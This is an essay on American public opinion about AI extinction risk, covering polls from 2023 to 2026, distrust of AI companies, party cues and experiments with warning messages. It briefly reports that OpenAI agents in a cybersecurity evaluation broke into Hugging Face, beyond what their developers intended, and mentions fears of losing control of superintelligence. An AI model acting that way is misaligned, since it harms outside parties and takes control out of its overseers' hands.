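- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
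- 16 September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Coxon's post drew over 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed Coxon, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter adds that Hubinger considered current models low-risk,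 so the estimate was mainly about future systems.

In the same week, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, they will probably lose control of it permanently, and most people could then die.

Others had already given estimates like Hubinger's. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, had put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10–20%. Elon Musk had put it as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance a year earlier that things go "really, really badly". If the public had grown used to such estimates, one more should have attracted little notice.

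It may have attracted so much attention partly because the circumstances were unusual. Coxon had given up a job over the danger, and a senior colleague still at the company agreed. That may have made it easier for others to take the danger seriously in public, which would fit Grace's account of how concern spreads.

But many people may have been hearing the warning for the first time. Axios describes millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. Anyone who learned this only in September 2026 can't have been tired of hearing it. People who work on AI risk have heard all these warnings, so they can easily overestimate how many the public has heard.

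### The same question over three years

YouGov asks people how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), the earliest survey here, was taken twelve days after the pause letter. In it, 19% of American adults were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. YouGov asked again that November, and at intervals until spring 2026. The table shows the combined percentage for each survey and how much time had passed since the latest warning on the list above.

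| Survey dates | People surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned | Time since the latest listed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | 12 days |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | 6 months |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | 18 months |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% | 21 months |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | 25 months |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | 6 months |

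The 36% for late 2024 also comes from YouGov, so a change of pollster can't explain the drop. Chance is unlikely to explain it either, because concern had fallen by ten percentage points and the margin of error was about four. YouGov found almost the same level in March 2025. In June, YouGov (2025) reported a rise to 43%, which is only slightly larger than chance would easily produce. The rise from 36% to the 45% in YouGov (2026) is much clearer.

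The share of people who were not at all concerned rose from 17% in April 2023 to 23% that November, then fell to 16% by spring 2026. The share who were unsure rose from 13% in April 2023 to 18% in spring 2026. Among people who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned in April 2023 and 54% in spring 2026.

The first figure may be slightly too high. In April 2023, YouGov first asked about a pause in AI development and mentioned "profound risks", which may have made people more anxious before they reached the question about extinction. If so, concern fell by less than ten points, and by 2026 it may have been above its true starting level. The two 2023 surveys also covered all adults, while the later ones covered only citizens, though this probably makes little difference.

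The question is also ambiguous. Someone who answers "somewhat concerned" may think extinction is fairly likely, or that it is unlikely but would be dreadful. This makes the 45% hard to interpret, but it matters less for the trend, because the question was equally ambiguous each time.

### Liberals and conservatives

Concern rose among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. If about a quarter of Americans are liberal, this increase alone would raise the national figure by about five points.

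Both groups lived through the same three years of warnings, so repetition alone can't explain why only one became more concerned. Politics probably explains part of the difference. President Trump, a Republican, had dismissed warnings about extinction, while Bernie Sanders, a senator on the left, had proposed a ban on superintelligence. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar division over AI's risks in general, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling them very serious.

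### Other polls, other questions

Several pollsters asked their own questions in September 2026, and some got much higher numbers than YouGov had in the spring. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned).

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives another widely reported figure. It almost certainly comes from a Public First poll of 2,064 adults, conducted for Politico on 13–15 September. Politico published the results on the same day as the headline, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the details. The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity was "almost certain" according to 17% of respondents,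 "significant" according to 20% and moderate according to 26%, for a total of 63%.

Those three answers add up to 63%, but the headline writer chose the word "fear." A person who calls a risk moderate may not be afraid of it, and only 37% chose one of the two stronger answers.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which could mean extinction or much smaller harms. In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked whether AI causing human extinction was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect", which measures what people believe rather than how much they worry. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry, but about AI's effects in general.

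Two American polls from earlier in 2026 produced lower figures. YouGov found that 41% of respondents were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. In a poll for the magazine The Argument, 27% of registered voters thought that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| What Americans said in 2026 | When | Share |
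|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac) | September | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Public First) | September | 63% |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race (YouGov) | Spring | 45% |
| Concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race (YouGov) | Early 2026 | 41% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI (The Argument) | May–June | 27% |

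The figure nearly triples between the first and last rows, which are four months apart, but much of the difference is probably due to the questions' wording rather than to growing fear of extinction. People can be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival and still think extinction very unlikely.

Some people who share Coxon and Hubinger's alarm may have a different danger in mind. The two were warning mainly about losing control of AI, but when Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

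We can't conclude much from small differences between these figures. For example, AI is a technology, so anyone concerned that AI will end the human race should also be concerned that a technology will. Yet the figure for "a technology" was four points lower than the figure for AI. The gap could be chance, or naming a specific danger may make it easier to imagine.

### Belief without salience

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. The Argument measured both salience and belief in a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. While 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

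By these figures, about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and gave AI priority. AI was a top issue for roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely and for 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but thinking that AI was likely to wipe out humanity seems to have made people hardly any more likely to treat it as a priority. Most voters who gave AI priority apparently had other reasons, perhaps including concern about their jobs.

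The headline's "don't care" is too strong. A voter limited to two issues may care about extinction and still choose healthcare and the cost of living. Coleman and colleagues found much the same when they asked Americans to rank extinction against other issues.

Another possibility is that many people don't hold the belief firmly. In YouGov's April 2023 polling, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. Nuclear weapons came first, at 70%. When Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans that month for the most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three causes, and nuclear war still came first, at 55%.

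Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will remain theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. Jain's example is the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. Polls had already shown that ending the right was unpopular, but not how badly the decision would hurt Republicans.

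The magazine's poll offers some support for this view. For most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation, but they did not oppose one for software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain's colleagues describe as the industries already most exposed to AI. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worried that AI would not become salient without a crisis. A crisis over jobs would leave time for a political response, but a loss of control over superintelligence might not.

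The poll was taken before the events of July and September, which may have changed voters' priorities. By the end of September, 91% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important that the United States establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. But people can support a safety rule without giving up anything else they want. To find out whether AI has become a higher priority for voters, a pollster would need to repeat a question that makes them choose between AI and other issues.

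### Does this look like desensitisation?

In December 2024, someone could have reasonably argued that the public was becoming desensitised. Concern had fallen ten points since the pause letter, even though AI systems had become more capable.

The timing doesn't fit habituation very well, though, because concern should have recovered during a rest from the warnings. Instead, it reached its lowest level after a year and a half without another warning as prominent as the two in 2023. But the rest wasn't complete, because researchers and executives kept giving less prominent warnings throughout this period. Downs's issue-attention cycle explains the timing better, although neither theory easily explains why concern rose between March and June 2025, several months before the book came out.

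YouGov polls found more concern about AI ending humanity among people more familiar with AI, though we might expect less if exposure made people less responsive. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of people overall. This is weak evidence, because worried people may read more about AI, and using a chatbot is not the same as hearing a warning.

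People could still have become somewhat desensitised without the figures showing it. AI was far more capable in spring 2026 than in April 2023, yet Americans were no more concerned, so they may have been responding less strongly to the same amount of evidence. Conservatives are the most likely example, since their concern had not risen even by September. But they may have doubted the warnings from the start, or followed Trump's lead.

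These polls survey different people each time, so they can't show which people changed their minds. They also measure only what people say. People could remain concerned about the danger while paying less attention to each new warning, like the students in the app-store experiment.

### Other causes of the rise

The warnings may not have caused much of the increase in concern since 2024. Axios notes that in a single year AI had become much better at acting autonomously, hacking and speeding up AI research. People who became more worried as a result were responding sensibly to the evidence, whether or not they had heard anyone warn about extinction.

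There had also been a serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Extinction has no precedent, but the break-in gave people a real example of AI agents doing something their developers had not intended. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

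Americans were also turning against AI for more ordinary reasons, including jobs, electricity bills and data centres. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. It was 52% in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*, and 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern among young adults also kept rising.

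Some people may have said they were concerned about extinction mainly because they had come to dislike AI in general. In YouGov's surveys, the share who expected AI to harm society rose from 34% in late 2024 to 47% in June 2025, then stood at 46% in spring 2026. Concern about extinction followed a similar path, from 36% to 43% and then 45%. But not every worry increased, as the share of workers who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

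Concern had already recovered to 45% by the start of April 2026, so neither the July break-in nor Coxon's post could have caused that recovery. Those events may have raised concern further by September, especially among liberals.

Quinnipiac's results suggest that any such effect was limited. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. But that question was about daily life, so the events of the summer may have made people more worried about human survival without changing their answers.

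### After September

Downs would expect the attention of September 2026 to fade as other problems arose. Polls taken that month can't show whether it did, and there is little evidence from the following weeks. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll, published on 8 October, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. That suggests considerable unease, but the question was about the pace of development, not extinction.

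AP-NORC's figure is lower than the 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents who wanted American companies to slow down or stop developing powerful AI. The difference doesn't show a decline, because Quinnipiac had people choose among four policies, while AP-NORC reported whether they thought progress was too fast.

Counts of internet searches could show how attention changed from week to week, but they would be weak evidence of what people believe. Someone who has just heard the term "p(doom)", informal shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, may look it up once and remain worried for years. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people seem to have paid less attention to climate change while remaining worried about it.

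YouGov could learn more by repeating its old question after news coverage has fallen. If concern stayed high while searches fell too, people would have stopped looking for information without changing their minds. A fall in concern back towards 36% would suggest the alarm was temporary, but YouGov would still need to find out whether people had grown tired of the warnings or had seen new evidence that the danger was smaller.

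## Why do many people distrust those who give the warning?

People judge a warning partly by who gives it, and some monkeys seem to do the same. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different calls for leopards, eagles and rival vervet groups. In 1988 the biologists Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth tested what happens when one monkey's calls become unreliable. *Information and uncertainty in meerkats and monkeys* (Allen, 2013) describes how they repeatedly played one monkey's call from a hidden loudspeaker, always while that monkey was out of the others' sight.

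One of the calls played over the loudspeaker was a monkey's "wrr", a trill that warns of a rival group. No rivals appeared, and the listeners stopped responding. They then ignored the same monkey's "chutter", which sounds different but also concerns rival groups, so they had not merely grown used to a sound. They responded at once to a different monkey's call, according to The Open University's *Vocal communication*.

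*Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996) reports that a vervet monkey who had learned to ignore an unreliable caller's leopard alarm still reacted strongly to that caller's eagle alarm.

The experiment suggests that listeners can discount an unreliable source without thinking about motives, but it doesn't show that people's distrust is limited to reliability. Cheney and Seyfarth think monkeys don't attribute thoughts to one another, whereas people who notice a mismatch between what someone says and thinks immediately suspect deceit. A version of the experiment with meerkats found no such effect, so the result doesn't hold for all animals.

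Capuchin monkeys offer a closer parallel to human suspicion. They sometimes give a predator alarm when there is no predator, which distracts other monkeys from food they are competing for. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012) reports that listeners often ignore alarms while competing for food. This may be a defence against deception, or hungry monkeys may just be reluctant to leave their food.

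### Fear as marketing

Many people distrust AI companies' warnings because the companies seem to gain from them. A company that calls its product dangerous is also telling people that the product is powerful. The law professor Ryan Calo made this case in a 2023 essay republished by The Wire Science, writing that "doomsaying is great marketing." Businesses that hear how powerful AI is will worry about being left behind without it, and politicians will worry about losing to China.

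Calo knows many of the people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction and thinks most of them are sincere. This makes the charge stronger, because it can be true even if nobody is lying. A company whose employees hold many different opinions can benefit just by tolerating the ones that are useful to it.

The usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first published only a small version, saying people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Newspapers described it as too dangerous to release. OpenAI then published larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

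Critics called OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 a publicity stunt. Withholding the model certainly made it more famous, and it is weak by today's standards. But OpenAI had warned about misuse, not extinction, and had described the staged release as an experiment. Either a cautious company or one seeking publicity could have behaved this way, so we can't tell from the episode which OpenAI was.

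In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and presents them as dangers. For example, someone who says a social network can control its users' minds makes the network's advertising sound very effective. Vinsel was mainly criticising academics and journalists, who may have no stake in the company.

The suspicion returned in September 2026, when Anthropic's Evan Hubinger posted about the chance of extinction. Axios reports that the post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and that many people saw it as either a terrible communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had earlier blamed such alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks and the co-hosts of a podcast also suggested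 that the latest uproar was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and competition from open-source AI.

### How well the charge holds up

Frightening people is an odd way to sell a product. Axios compares Hubinger's estimate to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The warning can attract investors only if they believe the product will be powerful but discount the risk that it will kill people. Some may do that, but others could conclude that governments will restrict the product.

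In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, agreed. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that stocks slipped the following Monday morning at the prospect of a slower build-out. The drop is weak evidence that their statements did not work as advertising, since it covers only one morning's trading.

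The concern is also older than the AI companies that may profit from repeating it. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the statistician I. J. Good discussed in 1965 whether people could keep an "ultraintelligent" machine under control. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

A warning may be true even if the people who give it profit from it. A locksmith who says your front door is easy to force may want to sell you a new lock, but you can check by examining the door. The locksmith's motive is a reason to get a second opinion, but it doesn't justify assuming the door is secure.

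The charge of criti-hype is harder to answer, because it concerns whether the technology can do what people fear. In 2023 Calo saw no obvious path from the models of the time to an AI that could get around every effort to contain it. Since then, OpenAI agents have broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation. This attack was far from causing extinction, but a real attack on another company is much harder to dismiss as a boast than a forecast.

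### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. It can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when a passenger warns a driver about a cyclist. It is less informative if the speaker gains by being believed.

A costly signal is an action with drawbacks so serious that most people wouldn't take it unless they meant it. Some animal alarm calls are similar. *Signalers and Receivers in Animal Communication* (Seyfarth and Cheney, 2003) notes that calling can reveal the caller's position to the predator. It also describes bluffs between rivals, which can work as long as they are rare.

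Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI researcher believes AI could kill everyone. The table uses invented figures to show how much the listener could learn from the researcher's actions.

| What the researcher does | Believers who would do this | Non-believers who would do this | Chance that the researcher is a believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns, with nothing to gain | 80% | 10% | 89% |
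| Warns, when warnings help the company | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Resigns, gives up money and warns | 5% | 0.1% | 98% |

Although few people who believe a warning would resign over it, hardly anyone who doesn't believe it would, so a resignation is strong evidence of sincerity. A warning that helps the company is much weaker evidence, even though just as many believers would give it, because people who don't believe it might give it too.

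Jacob Coxon's resignation fits the last row fairly well. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after about four months, two months too early to keep any shares in the company. Coxon told Axios that there was no longer anything to gain from inflating Anthropic's value. But Coxon gained a very large audience, and some people would give up money for that.

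A personal sacrifice, such as resigning from a job, shows only that a speaker is sincere. People have made greater sacrifices for beliefs that turned out to be false. A resignation is therefore a good answer to the charge of fear marketing, but it doesn't answer the charge of criti-hype, because someone can sincerely overestimate what a technology will do.

Believing only those who resign would also be a mistake. Some worried researchers stay because they hope to make the systems safer, and they know more about the newest models than people who have left. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones. This may be because they know more, but they probably also own more shares, so a sceptic could cite the same observation as evidence of marketing.

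Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. If the regulation really would ruin them, asking for it suggests they mean what they say. But they risk little by asking if they expect the government to refuse. We can learn more from how a company responds to a particular rule that would cost it money. Calo points out that Altman, who signed the 2023 statement, also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if regulation there became too burdensome.

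### Distrusting the companies and fearing AI

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some, and 3% had a lot.

Yet 73% of the same respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, at least 47% (74 + 73 − 100) must have been both distrustful and concerned, so distrust of AI companies doesn't prevent people from worrying about AI.

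It may even add to the worry. Respondents weren't told what they would be trusting the leaders to do. Someone who thinks the leaders exaggerate the danger would answer "none at all", but so would someone who thinks they are reckless and will cause a disaster. We therefore can't infer from the 74% figure how many people discount the leaders' warnings.

People who distrust a speaker can also look for confirmation instead of ignoring the warning. Adult vervet monkeys react immediately to an adult's alarm call, but look around first when the call comes from a young monkey. In Quinnipiac's poll, Americans broadly supported independent safety standards, which suggests that many want someone other than the companies to check.

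### Party cues

On 14 September 2026, President Trump wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He also suggested that the people demanding guardrails had warned about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that a week later he again attributed earlier predictions of doom to "the same people".

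The vervets that stopped trusting leopard alarms still trusted eagle alarms, but Trump was inviting people to extend their distrust of climate warnings to warnings about AI. This is a poor argument even by the standards of the cry-wolf effect, because climate scientists and AI researchers are mostly different people and the planet has continued to warm.

Trump later softened his position. In early November, Reuters reported that he had said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, while still opposing "any form of robust regulation".

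Such remarks could affect beliefs because many people take cues from their party's politicians. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a generous or a strict welfare policy. Liberal students supported even the strict policy if they thought Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported even the generous one if they thought Republicans did. But those experiments concerned policies, and someone who follows their party on welfare may still respond to a danger that its leader denies.

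The evidence about AI is limited. The growing gap between liberals and conservatives is consistent with people following party cues, but it may also arise because the two groups read different news or differ in how much they trust technology companies.

A survey from the two days after Trump's posts suggests that Republicans had not simply adopted his position. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports that 73% of Republican likely voters prioritised safety over innovation in AI, compared with 80% of Democrats. Only 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, although 77% approved of his overall performance. The one-page summary doesn't name the pollster, and "safety" is an easy word to favour. Two days may also be too short for Trump's position to spread among Republicans.

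Republicans were also getting conflicting cues. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW they took AI's risks seriously. Opposition to the industry also crossed party lines. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, notes that 47% of Republicans opposed data centres, even though Trump had called the backlash a Democratic hoax.

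The parties may disagree less about the danger than about what to give up to reduce it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) notes that in Politico's September poll, Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries. Someone can accept that AI might destroy humanity and still oppose slowing down, for example because they expect China to build it anyway.

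### Does one exaggerator discredit everyone else?

People who give careful warnings about AI often worry that other people's exaggerations will make the public stop believing them too. This is plausible, but there is very little direct evidence for it.

The vervets kept responding to other callers. In South Carolina, residents who had lived through two unnecessary evacuations had little trust in officials but much more in the Weather Channel. Both cases suggest that distrust can be limited to one source. But the vervets knew each other as individuals, and the residents could easily tell a governor from a television station. Most people can't tell one AI researcher from another, and a label such as "doomer" encourages them to treat all the researchers as one speaker.

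When one warning turns out to be unfounded, whether listeners should distrust the others depends on how independently the speakers reached their conclusions. If ten researchers rely on the same argument and one of them shows that it is wrong, listeners should lower their confidence in all ten. But if one researcher invents a number, that gives listeners little reason to doubt nine others who reached their estimates separately.

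An extreme speaker might even make others more persuasive. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found in experiments that radical tactics by one part of a protest movement made people more supportive of its moderate part, which looked more reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect. But the experiments measured support for a group, and people may like a moderate speaker better without believing that the danger is real.

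A direct test would have some people read an exaggerated warning and learn that it was false, then measure how much they believed a careful warning from someone else. The researchers could vary whether the two speakers shared an employer or a label. Until such results exist, speakers can at least avoid linking their reputations unnecessarily. When Hubinger wrote about what "we" believe, he also risked the credibility of his colleagues, including any who would have given a much lower estimate.

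## What have experiments with messages about AI risk found?

Several teams have tested messages about AI by giving different people different texts. Polls can't easily show what a warning does to the people who read it, because everyone in a country hears much the same news. In the experiments, a single text or talk usually leaves people more worried, at least for the rest of the session. But when people compare reasons to act, extinction tends to rank last. None of the experiments shows what happens when the same people hear the warning week after week.

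### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to extinction warnings mainly because they might take attention and resources from other AI problems. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to the 2023 statement on extinction, that a superintelligent AI is extremely unlikely to wipe out humanity, and that treating this as a global priority would do harm. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and researchers have limited time and money. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion settles on a few subjects. If extinction becomes one of them, surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers may get less attention than they should.

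They also argue that rules written with superintelligence in mind could interfere with other goals. For example, a law against publishing powerful AI models might help keep a dangerous system under control, but it could also make the industry less transparent and help a few companies dominate it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments tested part of the charge that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. If extinction talk distracts individuals, those who read about catastrophe should have become less concerned about present harms.

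People who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe and remained just as concerned about present harms. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, participants still worried much more about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about catastrophe, even after reading those headlines.

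This fits the research on the finite pool of worry, which found a limit on people's attention but not on their worry. An experiment like this one can't detect a limit on attention, because participants have to answer a question about every harm and so have time to think about each one. A newspaper editor has to choose which harms to put on the front page.

Richards and colleagues were also writing about regulators and funders, whom a survey of the public can't represent. So *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the result as evidence that warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open the effect on political agendas and funding. One could look for that effect by comparing the subjects of parliamentary hearings or research grants before and after the 2023 warnings.

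Even then, it would be hard to tell what caused any change, because ChatGPT appeared only a few months before those warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises this problem for one version of the distraction argument, which claims that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, and that these distract from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment made people worry about extinction.

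### What one text or talk can do

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans read one of four short explanations of why AI could be catastrophic. They spent about three minutes on it, and 79% said afterwards that it had made them more concerned. This figure is probably too high. Wilson only asked people after they had read the text how it had changed their views, which can lead them to report a change. He also had no control group, and twenty of the participants were his friends and family. The four texts didn't differ significantly in their effects.

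A safer method is to ask people for their views before and after they read. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this with 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as by writing that a model "thinks", changes readers' views. Among the 718 people who read neutral articles about AI, it seemed to make little or no difference.

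The other 97 read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and severe harms to society. Afterwards they took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for both changes. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more likely if people's views had changed than if they hadn't, and the answers about safety testing were 37 times more likely.

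A large Bayes factor means that a change is almost certainly real, but it doesn't measure the size of the change. With 97 people, factors of this size correspond very roughly to average changes of 0.6 and 0.35 standard deviations, which are still large for one sitting.

The result for safety testing is less reliable than the result for society, which came from asking the same question before and after the reading. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about testing each time, so the new wording may have changed people's answers. The readers of the neutral articles answered the same two sets of testing questions, and comparing them with the Doomsday readers would have shown how much the wording mattered. But Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers.

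The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed people's views on whether humans could lose control of AI, the question closest to a fear of extinction. The packet had little or no effect on whether people held users or developers responsible, or on whether they expected AI to replace human workers. A frightening text can apparently make readers think worse of AI in general without clearly changing their minds about the risk of losing control of it.

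In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a longer and livelier warning. At Harvard in March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics there, then discussed it with him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of those 89, 61% didn't change their answer, and those who had heard least about the subject changed theirs the most.

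| Had heard or read about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who had heard many warnings responded least to another one. This could be desensitisation, but it could also be that the talk gave them less new evidence than it gave the newcomers, because they had probably already considered most of the arguments. Only two experts lowered their estimates, though they made up 20% of the expert group.

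More puzzlingly, the newcomers arrived with estimates about as high as everyone else's. If hearing the arguments raised people's estimates permanently, those who had already heard many of them should have started higher. Perhaps the effect of earlier talks and articles had worn off, or people had since heard good counterarguments. Newcomers who chose to spend an evening on a book with that title may also have been unusually worried already.

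The audience was unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was around 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left early because the talk hadn't impressed them. There was no comparison group, so some of the rise could come from people giving the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. The speaker was one of the two researchers. People rated their familiarity only after the event, so some who had found it eye-opening may have decided they had known little before.

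### Ranking reasons to act

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues had 1,063 Americans judge 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

The researchers used a method called maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 / 18). A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas many people give high marks to everything on an ordinary rating scale.

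Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, which suggests that people don't reject every message about mass death. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. The theme was last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A ranking doesn't show whether any of the messages works. Suppose 2% of people would sign a petition without reading anything, 10% after reading about jobs and 8% after reading about extinction. Both messages would be very effective. If the figures were 2%, 2.2% and 2.1%, both would be nearly useless, but respondents could rank them in the same order. To tell these cases apart, Trippenbach and colleagues would have needed a group that read no message and a measure of what people believed or did afterwards.

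People may also misjudge what would move them to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with political action, and often felt it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore rank first and still lead to few letters to legislators.

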